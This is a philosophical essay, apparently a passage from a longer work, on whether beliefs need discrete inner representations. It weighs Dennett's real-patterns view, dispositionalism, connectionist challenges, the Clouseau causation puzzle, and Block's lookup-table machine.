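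One could in principle build a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program, from such parts. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a version able to copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across. Suppose a machine like this is playing chess against itself. One could predict its future by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But it takes far less effort, even in a world with one exact law and nothing hidden from view.

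Dennett thinks we save just as much calculation when we predict people's behavior this way. We can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but trying to predict it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles would be hopeless.

### Why the source of the pattern doesn't matter

Fodor explains the success of folk psychology by saying that sentence-like structures in the brain contain a cleaner version of the pattern. Frames A to F fit this explanation, since they were made by adding noise to a perfect bar code. Dennett therefore made another set of frames in almost the opposite way. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five points along the width of the frame and thinned out gradually on either side. He then repeatedly placed a small window, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed all the dots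 in it to the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp bars, though no clean set of bars had existed at any earlier stage.

You can tell the two sets apart by looking closely, because the edges in the new one are more often out of place. But Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to ignore this and describe both as bar code. He suggests that beliefs get much of their precision from language, because people have to put their attitudes into words, and words are more definite than whatever lies behind them. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and has to say how many. We are all used to less absurd versions of this demand, so it is easy to conclude that beliefs are sentences in the head.

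On the dispositional account, architecture is irrelevant because a belief is a profile of dispositions, whatever produces them. For Dennett, it is irrelevant because the test is whether belief ascriptions predict behaviour economically, and they can do so equally well whatever is inside. Someone can accept that there is a pattern in behaviour and still doubt that the brain contains a matching one. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, makes a similar point about physics. A list of the atoms in a box of water doesn't include a fluid, but the theory of fluids works, so there is a fluid in the box. If beliefs turn out to match particular parts of the brain, that will be a further discovery, and their existence doesn't depend on it. Wallace adds that there should be some lower-level explanation of why the intentional stance works, and of why it can fail after brain damage.

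The test does limit what can be inside a believer. A thermostat has so few connections with the world that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank. There is therefore little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition gives us more behaviour to predict from the intentional stance and requires more complicated machinery. That machinery must be able to produce the behaviour, but it need not contain a separate part for each belief.

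In 1981 Dennett still expected some version of Fodor's hypothesis that the brain uses sentence-like representations to prove correct, because a brain with a finite number of cells can learn new words and theories almost without limit, and language was the only known system of representation that could explain this. Stich said in 1988 that connectionist models had since made Dennett's doubts about inner sentences much easier to defend. The models simulated some kinds of behaviour that nobody had known how to simulate without sentence-like representations, so Fodor's explanation of why folk psychology works was no longer the only one.

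But Stich thought that the same models threatened Dennett's own position. He argued that if the best theory of behaviour is connectionist and folk psychology can't be reduced to it, there are no beliefs. Predictive success doesn't show otherwise, because many discredited theories also predicted well. Ptolemy's circles captured a real regularity in where the planets appear in the sky, though no such circles guide the planets. Stich is right if belief ascriptions posit inner states as Ptolemy posited circles, but connectionist models don't discredit these ascriptions if they only describe a regularity, as Dennett holds. The models' success doesn't settle which view is true, so Stich's argument still depends on the premise that beliefs are discrete inner states.

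### Two interpreters of one person

Dennett places himself in the middle of a range of views about how real beliefs are. At one end is Fodor, whom he calls an "industrial-strength" realist. Donald Davidson, who like Dennett thought that interpretation reveals what people believe, is a more ordinary realist, and Dennett's own realism is mild. Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. At the other end is Churchland, who denies that there are beliefs.

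Davidson and Dennett both accept W. V. Quine's thesis that there can be different but equally good interpretations of the same person. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but describe the same facts. Dennett finds the comparison too comforting, because the two scales never lead to different predictions. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, interpreting a woman called Ella. Their interpretations are broadly alike but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

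Even if Brown turns out to be right, his account of Ella need not be the true one, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, such as when Ella chose between steak and lobster. If neither can find any order in his failures that would help him improve, both can reasonably treat them as noise. Dennett concludes that two interpretations could ascribe quite different beliefs to Ella and both describe real patterns, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Some interpretations would still be plainly wrong, probably including any that can be defended only by saying that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil because of some earlier fantasy.

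The argument shows that such a tie is possible, not that it is common. In 1981 Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of a human being were a negligible risk in practice. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts as well as the signal allows. Even that model would not show which of Brown's and Jones's simpler interpretations was right, because each of them accepts some errors in return for a method he can use.

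Dennett answers Rorty by pointing out that folk psychology has a record of successful prediction. Many people see patterns in astrology, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Churchland accepts that folk psychology predicts well but expects neuroscience to find a much better pattern. Dennett grants that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but its predictions might take so much calculation that few people would want to use it. In that case, the description would give us no more reason to stop talking about beliefs than atomic physics gives us to stop talking about tables and chairs.

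### Is the test too weak?

Some patterns that look bogus pass the compression test. One could describe frame D as stripes five dots wide, then say that dots 6 to 15 in every twenty have the opposite colour, and finally list the nine or so dots that are still wrong. This description is clumsy but still much shorter than 900 bits, so the narrow stripes are a real pattern in the frame if Dennett's definition is read literally.

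McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, concludes that if any pattern is real, then all of them are. He starts from the fact that any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and whatever remains when you subtract it. He argues that neither economy of description nor success in predicting new data can pick out the patterns that correspond to something in the world. Some of his examples are compatible with Dennett's view. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Oceanographers explain the first difference by the Earth's rotation and the second by variations in gravity. Both patterns are in the same data, and there is no reason to choose between them.

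The narrow stripes are a better objection, but Dennett's answer about the lectern suggests that a pattern should count only if leaving it out would make the description longer or the predictions worse. The stripes fail this test because it is simpler to identify the bar code directly. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent such perverse examples expect too much of a definition, which need not decide by itself which patterns deserve attention. This is reasonable for a general theory of patterns, but anyone who uses the definition to show that beliefs are real needs the stronger requirement.

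Tyler Millhouse argued in 2021 that economical prediction is too weak a test for another reason: it may not show what a system is actually doing. Suppose two computers sort lists of names. One repeatedly swaps neighbouring names, while the other splits the list, sorts each half and merges the results. Their outputs are identical, so a model of either method predicts both machines' outputs equally well. One could tell the machines apart by timing them or looking at their inner states. Dennett's view allows this, but he gives no rule for which data to include.

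According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse holds that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation needed to find it in the system. An interpretation is a rule that matches the system's physical states to states of the model, and it is simple if a short program can compute it. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* quotes his explanation that such rules are simpler when the physical states matched to the same model state resemble one another and differ from the rest. A short rule is enough to read "too cold" from the position of a thermostat's metal strip, but finding a game of chess in the movement of leaves would take a rule with a separate entry for almost every arrangement of the leaves.

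This makes inner structure relevant again, because the interpretation starts from the system's physical states and not just its outputs. How much that structure matters for belief depends on what the short program may do. If it may only compare a network's weights with a template, Networks A and B are a problem, because their weights differed throughout and there may be no short template that fits every network storing the information that dogs have fur. But a short program can also calculate what a network would do. It could feed in the string for "Dogs have fur" and check whether the output is above 0.9. The same program would work for both networks, however complicated their weights, without having to find a separate part that stores this information.

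If the program may do this, Millhouse's criterion adds little to a test of dispositions. The stricter version gives architecture a role, but it wouldn't require propositional modularity, since one simple rule might read many beliefs from the same set of units. Dennett's defenders could also deny that the stricter version suits belief. Unlike the question of which sorting method a computer uses, the question of whether Alice believes that it is raining may not be about inner workings.

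## Whether such beliefs can cause and explain behaviour

Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered a dispositional reply to their own argument and credit the philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson with suggesting something like it. On this reply, the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation when it receives the sentence "Dogs have fur", rather than the pattern itself, which comes and goes. In Network A, their small network for judging sentences about animals, this sentence sets the four hidden units to 21, 75, 73 and 12. The network keeps its disposition to produce this pattern while it processes other sentences, much as people keep their beliefs while they sleep.

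Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last long enough to be beliefs, but they object that the dispositions can't act as causes one at a time. Suppose a butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either belief or both. He may also have worked it out some time ago and only be reporting it now. People assume there is a fact about which of these happened. But in Network A the same weights underlie every disposition, so Ramsey and colleagues can make no sense of the claim that one disposition contributed to a response and another did not.

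Part of the trouble is that Network A reaches each verdict in a single pass. It can extend what it has learned to a new sentence, such as "Cats have legs", but it has no separate steps in which it might draw on one learned sentence and not another. A network that reasoned in steps would pass through intermediate states, which might differ between an inference from the belief about the hotel and an inference from the belief about the train, even if both beliefs were spread over the same weights. Egan likewise suggests that a network's current activations may explain which belief is at work. She also points out that the argument works only if distributed representations have no effects of their own, and that no attempt is made to show this.

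The Clouseau case is still a problem for dispositionalists, including those who treat a belief as a profile of the whole person rather than a disposition of a network. Clouseau has the profiles for both beliefs whichever one he uses, so we can't tell from the profiles alone which one that is.

### Would he have inferred it anyway?

Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes a test proposed by Andy Clark, in which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. The test doesn't require finding the belief anywhere in the brain. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, Britain's emergency number. She would not have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief caused the call and the second did not, however thoroughly her brain mixes them together.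 Clark rejects propositional modularity but agrees that we must be able to say which beliefs caused what. He also requires a true believer to grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life.

Stich replies that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose he thought only of the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Then, by Clark's test, the train belief was not a cause, even though it was the one he used. Stich thinks such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

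This difficulty affects counterfactual tests of causation in general. The mains supply powers a hospital's lights even if a backup generator would keep them on without it. We can tell that the mains is powering them by tracing the current. Similarly, a dispositionalist who wants to say which belief Clouseau used needs facts about what happened when he made the inference.

Some of these facts are about his experience, which Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism already includes. Clouseau may have pictured the shuttered hotel or muttered about the timetable. His later dispositions may also depend on which belief he relied on. If he relied only on his belief about the train and someone tells him that it was running after all, he will probably waver until he thinks of the hotel. The news should not trouble him if he relied only on his belief about the hotel. We can learn all this without knowing where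 his brain stores either belief.

An unconscious inference might leave no such traces. A dispositionalist could then look for a difference in the brain without giving up her theory, because she would be asking how Clouseau made the inference, not what made him a believer. Or she could say that the question has no answer.

Schwitzgebel takes the second course with a different example. In a blog post that downes.ca reproduces, he describes Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles in the refrigerator door, and so on. If such beliefs vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. If specific stored representations cause actions, some exact number of these beliefs must have got her off the couch, perhaps one, 37 or 814,406.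 Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification and thinks it is a pseudo-problem. He compares ascribing a belief to sketching the outline of a complicated shape, since several sketches can be accurate and none has to be the one correct description.

This is convincing for Cynthia, whose beliefs are near-duplicates of one another. There may be no answer in Clouseau's case either, though that is harder to accept because his two beliefs concern different things and he could easily have had either without the other. Suppose someone's wages and a gift from her aunt go into the same bank account, and she then pays her rent. Either sum would have covered it, and there is no fact about which one did. If Clouseau's brain combined his two grounds in a similar way, people would be wrong to assume that one of them, or both, must have led to his conclusion. He could still have had both beliefs,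 just as both sums were in the account.

### How much everyday psychology assumes

The argument for eliminativism depends on what people are committed to when they explain behaviour by beliefs. Egan thinks they are committed only to inner causes of some kind, and argues that a cause can be distinct at one level of description without being distinct at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even if the chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry. Her general point is sound, although the example is poor because the chemistry of that gene is unusually well understood. An economist can treat a tax cut and a fall in interest rates as separate causes of higher spending, even though no list of purchases divides neatly into those caused by each.

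Egan also answers a stricter demand from the philosopher Martin Davies. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies thinks our ordinary idea of a thinker requires the same inner state to cause both inferences. Distributed networks usually have no such state. In one well-known example, the pattern of activation for coffee in a cup resembles the pattern for coffee in a jar, but the two patterns have no identical part that stands for coffee. Egan accepts that a single capacity, mastery of the concept of a bachelor, explains both inferences. She denies that everyday psychology includes any claim about what happens in the brain when someone exercises that capacity.

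Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents defenders of propositional modularity with a dilemma. If they mean only that something in the head implements our beliefs, as particles implement a thought, then a connectionist brain could meet the requirement as well as any other. If they mean that the brain works with separate, sentence-like items, then they need evidence that ordinary people are committed to this, and Bogdan finds none. When he observes his own idle thinking, he finds half-formed ideas that interrupt one another, which would suit connectionism better than orderly sentences.

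The way we ascribe attitudes doesn't provide the evidence either. We can say that David believes the sand is hot whether he is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that he thinks about heat as we do. We can say that a woman saw the boat or that she saw that it was approaching, but nobody concludes from the difference in grammar that she has two kinds of vision. Bogdan suspects that everyday psychology explains thinking successfully because its explanations don't depend on how the brain produces thought.

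His examples are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people take beliefs to be sentences in the head, but they are weaker against the Clouseau case, which requires two causes but no sentences. On that case, Bogdan suggests that when we ascribe causal roles to beliefs, we may not mean to trace actual paths through the mind. He can predict from his own experience of beaches that David will stay off the hot sand, without knowing the path from David's belief to his behaviour. But people sometimes care about the path. If an employer had two sufficient reasons to dismiss someone, her lateness and her union membership, a tribunal may want to know which one he acted on.

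### Explaining without a separate cause

Egan counts Jackson and the philosopher Philip Pettit among those who share her view. In 1990 Jackson and Pettit described what they called program explanation. Suppose that a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. The impact of particular molecules breaks the glass, but at that temperature some molecules or other were almost bound to hit it hard enough. The temperature therefore explains the crack, even though on their view it does not break the glass. In the same way, Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge can explain why he goes there. Anyone who has that belief and wants a beer will be in some neural state or other that takes him to the fridge, and Joe would have gone even if his neural state had been slightly different.

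Program explanation shows how a belief can be relevant to behaviour without being a separate part of the brain. It doesn't solve the Clouseau problem. Clouseau's belief about the hotel and his belief about the train each made his conclusion more or less inevitable, so both would explain it, even if he used only one.

Egan sees no reason to think that "because" works differently in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" than in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Schwitzgebel replies that such sentences are no evidence that people think of beliefs as deep inner causes. We also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, which cites a disposition, and that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential, which doesn't cite a cause at all.

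Egan has further evidence from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Researchers in that field hold that people regard beliefs and desires as causes. But they also hold that people regard lasting character traits, the standard example of dispositions, as causes. So the evidence suggests that people think beliefs cause behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they think beliefs are something other than dispositions.

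Explanations that cite dispositions can be informative, even if they seem as empty as the one Molière mocked, in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. We learn something when we are told that a glass broke because it was fragile, since a sturdy glass might also have broken if someone had hit it with a hammer. Belief explanations are more informative because a belief involves many different dispositions. If Joe went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it, we can also expect him to offer a guest a beer and to be surprised if there is none. We would expect neither if he had gone there to put away the milk.

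Whether a disposition causes the behaviour it explains is a separate question. When a reader raised it in the comments on the post about Cynthia, Schwitzgebel said his view allows dispositions to be causes, but he did not want to commit himself because some theories of dispositions deny that they are. This is a reasonable position for someone defining belief, but anyone who shares Egan's view of everyday explanation will find it incomplete.

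In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), as Schwitzgebel reports it, Krzysztof Posłajko agrees with the eliminativists that the everyday concept of belief requires "underlying mental causes" and "stored internal states". But he holds that even if there are no such causes or states, beliefs exist and we can ascribe them truly and usefully. He thinks people are wrong only about what kind of thing a belief is, so we should revise the concept. Schwitzgebel thinks the concept was never that definite and that dispositionalism is one acceptable way of making it precise.

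Both reject the step from "there are no discrete inner causes" to "there are no beliefs". Posłajko seems to have the better account of how people think about Clouseau, because people expect there to be a fact about which belief he used, and a dispositionalist can't guarantee that there always is one. On Posłajko's view, that expectation may be false.

### The case from cognitive science

If ordinary talk is unclear or mistaken about what beliefs are, psychology might be a better guide. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that beliefs are stored mental representations with a language-like structure, and that experiments have revealed laws about how people acquire and change them.

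They first argue that a disposition to act needs a mental event to set it off, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is the basis of the disposition, meaning the underlying condition that gives a thing that disposition. But they argue that the basis can't be neural, because no one type of brain state corresponds to a given belief, and a huge assortment of different states could hardly produce reliable behaviour. If the basis consists of mental representations, the dispositionalist has become a representationalist. If she says instead that beliefs cause nothing, she can't explain how believing one thing leads people to infer another.

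The claim about neural states is weak. Wine glasses and dry biscuits are fragile for different reasons, but both break reliably when dropped. Different brain states in different people could likewise produce the same conduct. The event that triggers a disposition also doesn't have to be the activation of a stored sentence, since Joe may go to the fridge because he feels thirsty or because a guest asks for a beer. The point about inference is harder to answer. A dispositionalist has to say that some of Clouseau's dispositions led him to acquire others, and explaining how requires some account of the mechanism. Schwitzgebel accepts that there is such a mechanism and denies only that having a belief consists in having it.

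Some of the experiments that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite concern the form in which people hold information. In one, people who sorted playing cards into a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. In another, people who had read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" responded faster to an 8 after seeing a 3 too briefly to notice it. An unnoticed 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3, which suggests that the brain had automatically applied a rule of logic to the form of the sentence.

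A dispositionalist could say that slow sorting is part of the profile for believing that one's task is to collect non-diamonds and non-hearts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum fairly object that this leaves the slowness unexplained. These results are good evidence that people use structured representations during a task, but the participants had only just read the sentences, so we can infer little from them about how people store long-held beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the finding that people recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly after reading "doctor". That effect probably depends on long-term memory, but a link between two concepts is not a belief about doctors or nurses.

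Other experiments concern how beliefs change. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do the boring task of turning knobs, then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. They paid some people $1 for this lie and others $20. Those paid $1 later reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 found this hard to reconcile with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task had been fun. The general theory is that evidence against a belief causes discomfort, called dissonance, which people relieve in whatever way is easiest.

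Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss one of Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between belief. A mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels dread when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She also openly deplores the parenting of a friend whose child smokes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that she has stored two contradictory beliefs, and that condemning her friend relieves the dissonance she feels when something brings both to mind. Schwitzgebel's description includes the condemnation but doesn't explain why it accompanies her denial and dread.

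This is their best argument, because it explains why someone with certain dispositions should have a further one that nobody would have deduced from them. But it isn't clear that the explanation needs discrete representations. A dispositionalist could accept as a law that people whose dispositions conflict in this way feel discomfort and try to relieve it, without saying how the brain produces this response.

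Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are less persuasive about the "sleeper effect", in which a claim that people rejected because of its source gains credibility over time. They ask how a disposition could get stronger if nobody exercises it. But dispositions often get stronger without being exercised, as when a rubber band becomes more likely to snap after years in a drawer.

Schwitzgebel's main reply is that studying human architecture gives us a science of belief in humans, or perhaps in mammals, whereas a general account should also cover aliens and any machines that might have beliefs. He compares his approach to personality psychology, which isn't unscientific just because it describes people's dispositions. His blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* adds that it is too early to commit to representationalism even for humans, because it is unclear whether the brain's representations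 are like sentences, maps, or neither.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if representations explain the main facts about belief, it makes no sense to deny that they are part of what belief is. But chemical bonds explain why glass is fragile, and we still don't define fragility by those bonds, because things without them can be fragile too. Suppose an alien felt no discomfort when its beliefs conflicted but otherwise behaved and felt as Joe does about the beer. If the laws of dissonance were part of what belief is, the alien would have no beliefs, which is hard to accept. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could avoid this conclusion by limiting their theory to humans. The theory might then be right about how people believe things, but it would not refute dispositionalism as an account of what all believers have in common.

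Moore and Botterill's argument relies less on experiments. They hold that beliefs are information and that dispositions are only effects of that information. Someone who knows some geology may believe that the rocks under her feet contain lithium and never act on it. If industry comes to need lithium for batteries, the same belief may start to affect much of what she does. They conclude that the belief can't consist of those dispositions, and they compare defining it that way to defining the distance between two places by journey times by various kinds of transport.

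A dispositionalist can answer that the geologist was always disposed to act on the lithium if it became valuable, so her dispositions never changed. This helps, but it doesn't explain why many dispositions can change together. When Joe learns that his roommate drank the last beer, he stops looking for one in the fridge, stops offering beer to guests and no longer expects to find any. These changes very probably have a common cause inside him, because so many happen at once.

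This is a good reason to think that people carry information which causes their dispositions, but not that they carry it in separate pieces. Moore and Botterill themselves say that beliefs can have the form of maps, images or remembered smells. A city map shows which of any two stations is further north without a separate entry for each pair. If memory works at all like this, a belief can be information in the brain without being stored there as a separate piece.

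### Stored and tacit beliefs

A map of this kind makes it hard to say which beliefs a person has stored. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, thinks this is a serious problem for what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism. On that view, a person who believes something normally has a representation with exactly that content, which is either present or absent. If Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge, she presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, but no brain has room for a separate representation of each.

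Representationalists distinguish core beliefs, which the brain stores, from tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from them. For example, Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. From this she can work out that there are fewer than five bottles there, that there is beer in the fridge, and much else.

Schwitzgebel objects that stored beliefs then become the exception. If Cynthia stored even 1 per cent of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would have ten million representations of one trivial fact. He also thinks that treating whatever a person can quickly derive as a belief counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 4, but most people presumably didn't believe it until they did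 the sum. Worse, everything follows from a contradiction, so someone with two contradictory beliefs might tacitly believe everything.

The last objection is the weakest, because a representationalist can count a conclusion as believed only if the person would readily draw it, and people with contradictory beliefs don't go on to infer everything. Even this needs some care, because the example of 112 shows that speed alone doesn't distinguish already believing something from being disposed to come to believe it.

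Schwitzgebel also doubts that there is any evidence for a sharp line between core and tacit beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had argued that reaction times could provide such evidence because, other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. A person who has stored only that there are eight planets should therefore confirm this faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127. They add that speed alone is not decisive, since remembering an old password may take longer than realising that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel grants that comparing response times might be a start, but doubts that anyone could separate the effect of storage from the time it takes to understand the words and from other sources of difficulty.

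This seems too pessimistic. Researchers could have two groups memorise different sentences about the same fridge, so that half the participants had memorised each test sentence and the other half could only infer it. Differences in wording would then cancel out. But even a clear result would concern sentences that people had deliberately learned, and might not apply to what Cynthia stores when she simply looks in the fridge.

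Cynthia might store a single complex representation, such as a labelled map of the kitchen. Schwitzgebel objects that too much follows from a map as well. If the map contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which someone ignorant of geometry doesn't believe. He also objects that the whole map would be too complex to hold in mind at once, so Cynthia could use only some aspects of it, and he thinks we would again have to ask which ones. This second objection is less damaging than the first, because she can attend to the part of the map that shows the fridge without choosing among a billion sentences about the fridge's contents.

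The distinction between core and tacit beliefs also weakens the claim that only stored items can explain behaviour. Suppose two friends visit Cynthia and she offers them each a beer, keeping one for herself, because she believes there are at least three. This is a good explanation even if all she has stored is that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. Egan notes that representationalists have analysed such unstored beliefs as dispositions without explaining how they play a role in a mental process. Representationalists could say that the stored belief caused her action and that the belief we cited is a convenient stand-in for it. But most everyday explanations would then cite a belief that is not itself the inner cause, which is close to what the dispositionalist says about all such explanations.

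## Systems that behave like believers for the wrong reasons

If a belief needs no inner part of its own, anything that behaves like a believer would seem to have beliefs, whatever produces the behavior. Critics of dispositional and real-patterns accounts think this counts too many things as believers. Their usual examples are a thermostat, a machine that looks up all its answers in a table, and a human body under remote control. The table is a real problem for these accounts, while the thermostat is fairly harmless.

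### The thermostat

A thermostat turns on the boiler when the room falls below 65 degrees. We can predict this by supposing that the thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees and believes the room is colder.

Whether a behavioural dispositionalist has to agree depends on how she defines belief. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which someone believes a claim if she is disposed to do what would satisfy her desires if the claim and her other beliefs were true. If we grant the thermostat a desire for warmth, closing the switch would satisfy that desire if the room were cold, so by this definition the thermostat believes that the room is cold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept a similar result for simple programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

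Schwitzgebel's account doesn't commit him to saying that a thermostat believes a room is cold. People with that belief put on sweaters, shut windows, warn their guests and feel chilly, whereas a thermostat only closes a switch. It has so little of the belief's dispositional profile that he could deny it has the belief even if he left experiences such as feeling chilly out of the profile.

A real-patterns theorist considers what ascribing beliefs to a thermostat adds to an explanation of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a rough standard on which beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well if the explanation is sufficiently simple and makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is about as simple as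 citing gravity, but it predicts less well, since an apple with that desire would presumably roll off any ledge it landed on. Similarly, "the switch closes below 65 degrees" is at least as simple as an explanation that appeals to the thermostat's beliefs, and it predicts better when something goes wrong, such as the boiler breaking down. Someone who wanted a warm room would then try something else, but the thermostat just keeps the switch closed.

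*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* uses a "unity condition" to distinguish animals from thermostats. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers those cases and no others. They are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. With a thermostat, one mechanism accounts for everything the belief was supposed to explain.

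Dennett is more willing to grant thermostats beliefs. He allows them about half a dozen, "going along with the gag", and sees no "magic moment" at which more elaborate devices start to represent the world. But he also requires a believer's behaviour to be "voluminously" predictable. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) explains that he is impressed by our ability to make as many predictions about people as we like, whenever we need them, and find that most are right. No single success counts for much. We run out of predictions about a thermostat almost at once, so calling it a believer of the most minimal kind is a small concession.

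### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that can't be dismissed in this way. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

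By intelligence, Block means having any thought or reason at all, and his target is the view that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent. The example applies to belief too, though a machine that only types has a limited dispositional profile for most beliefs, because it never does things like look in the fridge. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, makes it unintelligent. Block also describes a robot that works on the same principle. He points out that an intelligent being could have eyes that pass on only coarse pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each.

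One might object that the table eventually runs out of replies, whereas a person can keep talking. Block replies that people also stop talking when they die, and that the programmers could prepare enough conversation for a lifetime. A dispositionalist could say that death excuses the person but running out of replies doesn't excuse the machine, though it is hard to see how she could justify this without describing how each works inside.

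A behavioural dispositionalist therefore has to say that the robot has beliefs, just as she would have to say that a block of balsa wood had beliefs if it behaved in the right way. This is a serious problem for her view. Adding cognitive dispositions doesn't help if she explains them as further tendencies to behave, since a robot that hears there is beer in the fridge will also tell people that there is beer in the house.

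A dispositionalist who includes experience in the profile can say that a robot that feels nothing is an in-between case at best. That is easier to accept, but it doesn't really answer Block, whose complaint is about thought, not feeling. If each entry in the table also produced the appropriate feeling, the robot would fit the whole profile even though its answers still came from a table.

A real-patterns theorist can't say about this machine what she said about the thermostat. Its workings can be explained in a few sentences, but predicting its replies from that explanation also requires the table. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred such sentences in an hour's conversation, which allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Saying that the machine believes its nephew is asking silly questions is far shorter than the table, so the ascription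 easily passes the compression test. The unity condition doesn't exclude the machine either. Every reply comes from the same kind of search, so the mechanism doesn't show what the replies about the nephew have in common.

### Could there be such a table?

Dennett's main reply is that such a machine could never exist. A rough calculation supports him. Even a smaller table, storing one reply to each possible remark, would need (10¹⁵)⁶ = 10⁹⁰ entries by the sixth remark, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. If people had only a million sensible things to say at each turn, the table would still exceed that number at the fourteenth remark. The problem is worse for the robot, because an eye with just 900 black-or-white dots, as many as in one of Dennett's frames, can receive 2⁹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10²⁷¹, in a single glance.

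Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett doesn't think a theory of mind has to cover every logical possibility. He compares belief with magnetism. Magnets attract iron and have a certain internal alignment. If physicists ever found something with only one of these properties, their whole theory of magnetism would be in doubt, and that would matter far more than whether to call the thing a magnet.

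This is a good reason not to build a theory of belief around the table, but it doesn't show that behaviour matters more than structure, since physicists could just as well define magnets by their internal alignment. Dennett prefers to start from behaviour because folk psychology already predicts it well and because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. He also applies the standard of physical possibility inconsistently, since his own Martians, who predict Wall Street particle by particle, are probably no more possible than Block's table.

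Schwitzgebel is even less able to give this reply, because he argues for dispositionalism from imagined cases. He says that the alien Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge whatever we might later find inside the alien, so he has to consider what he would say if we found a lookup table.

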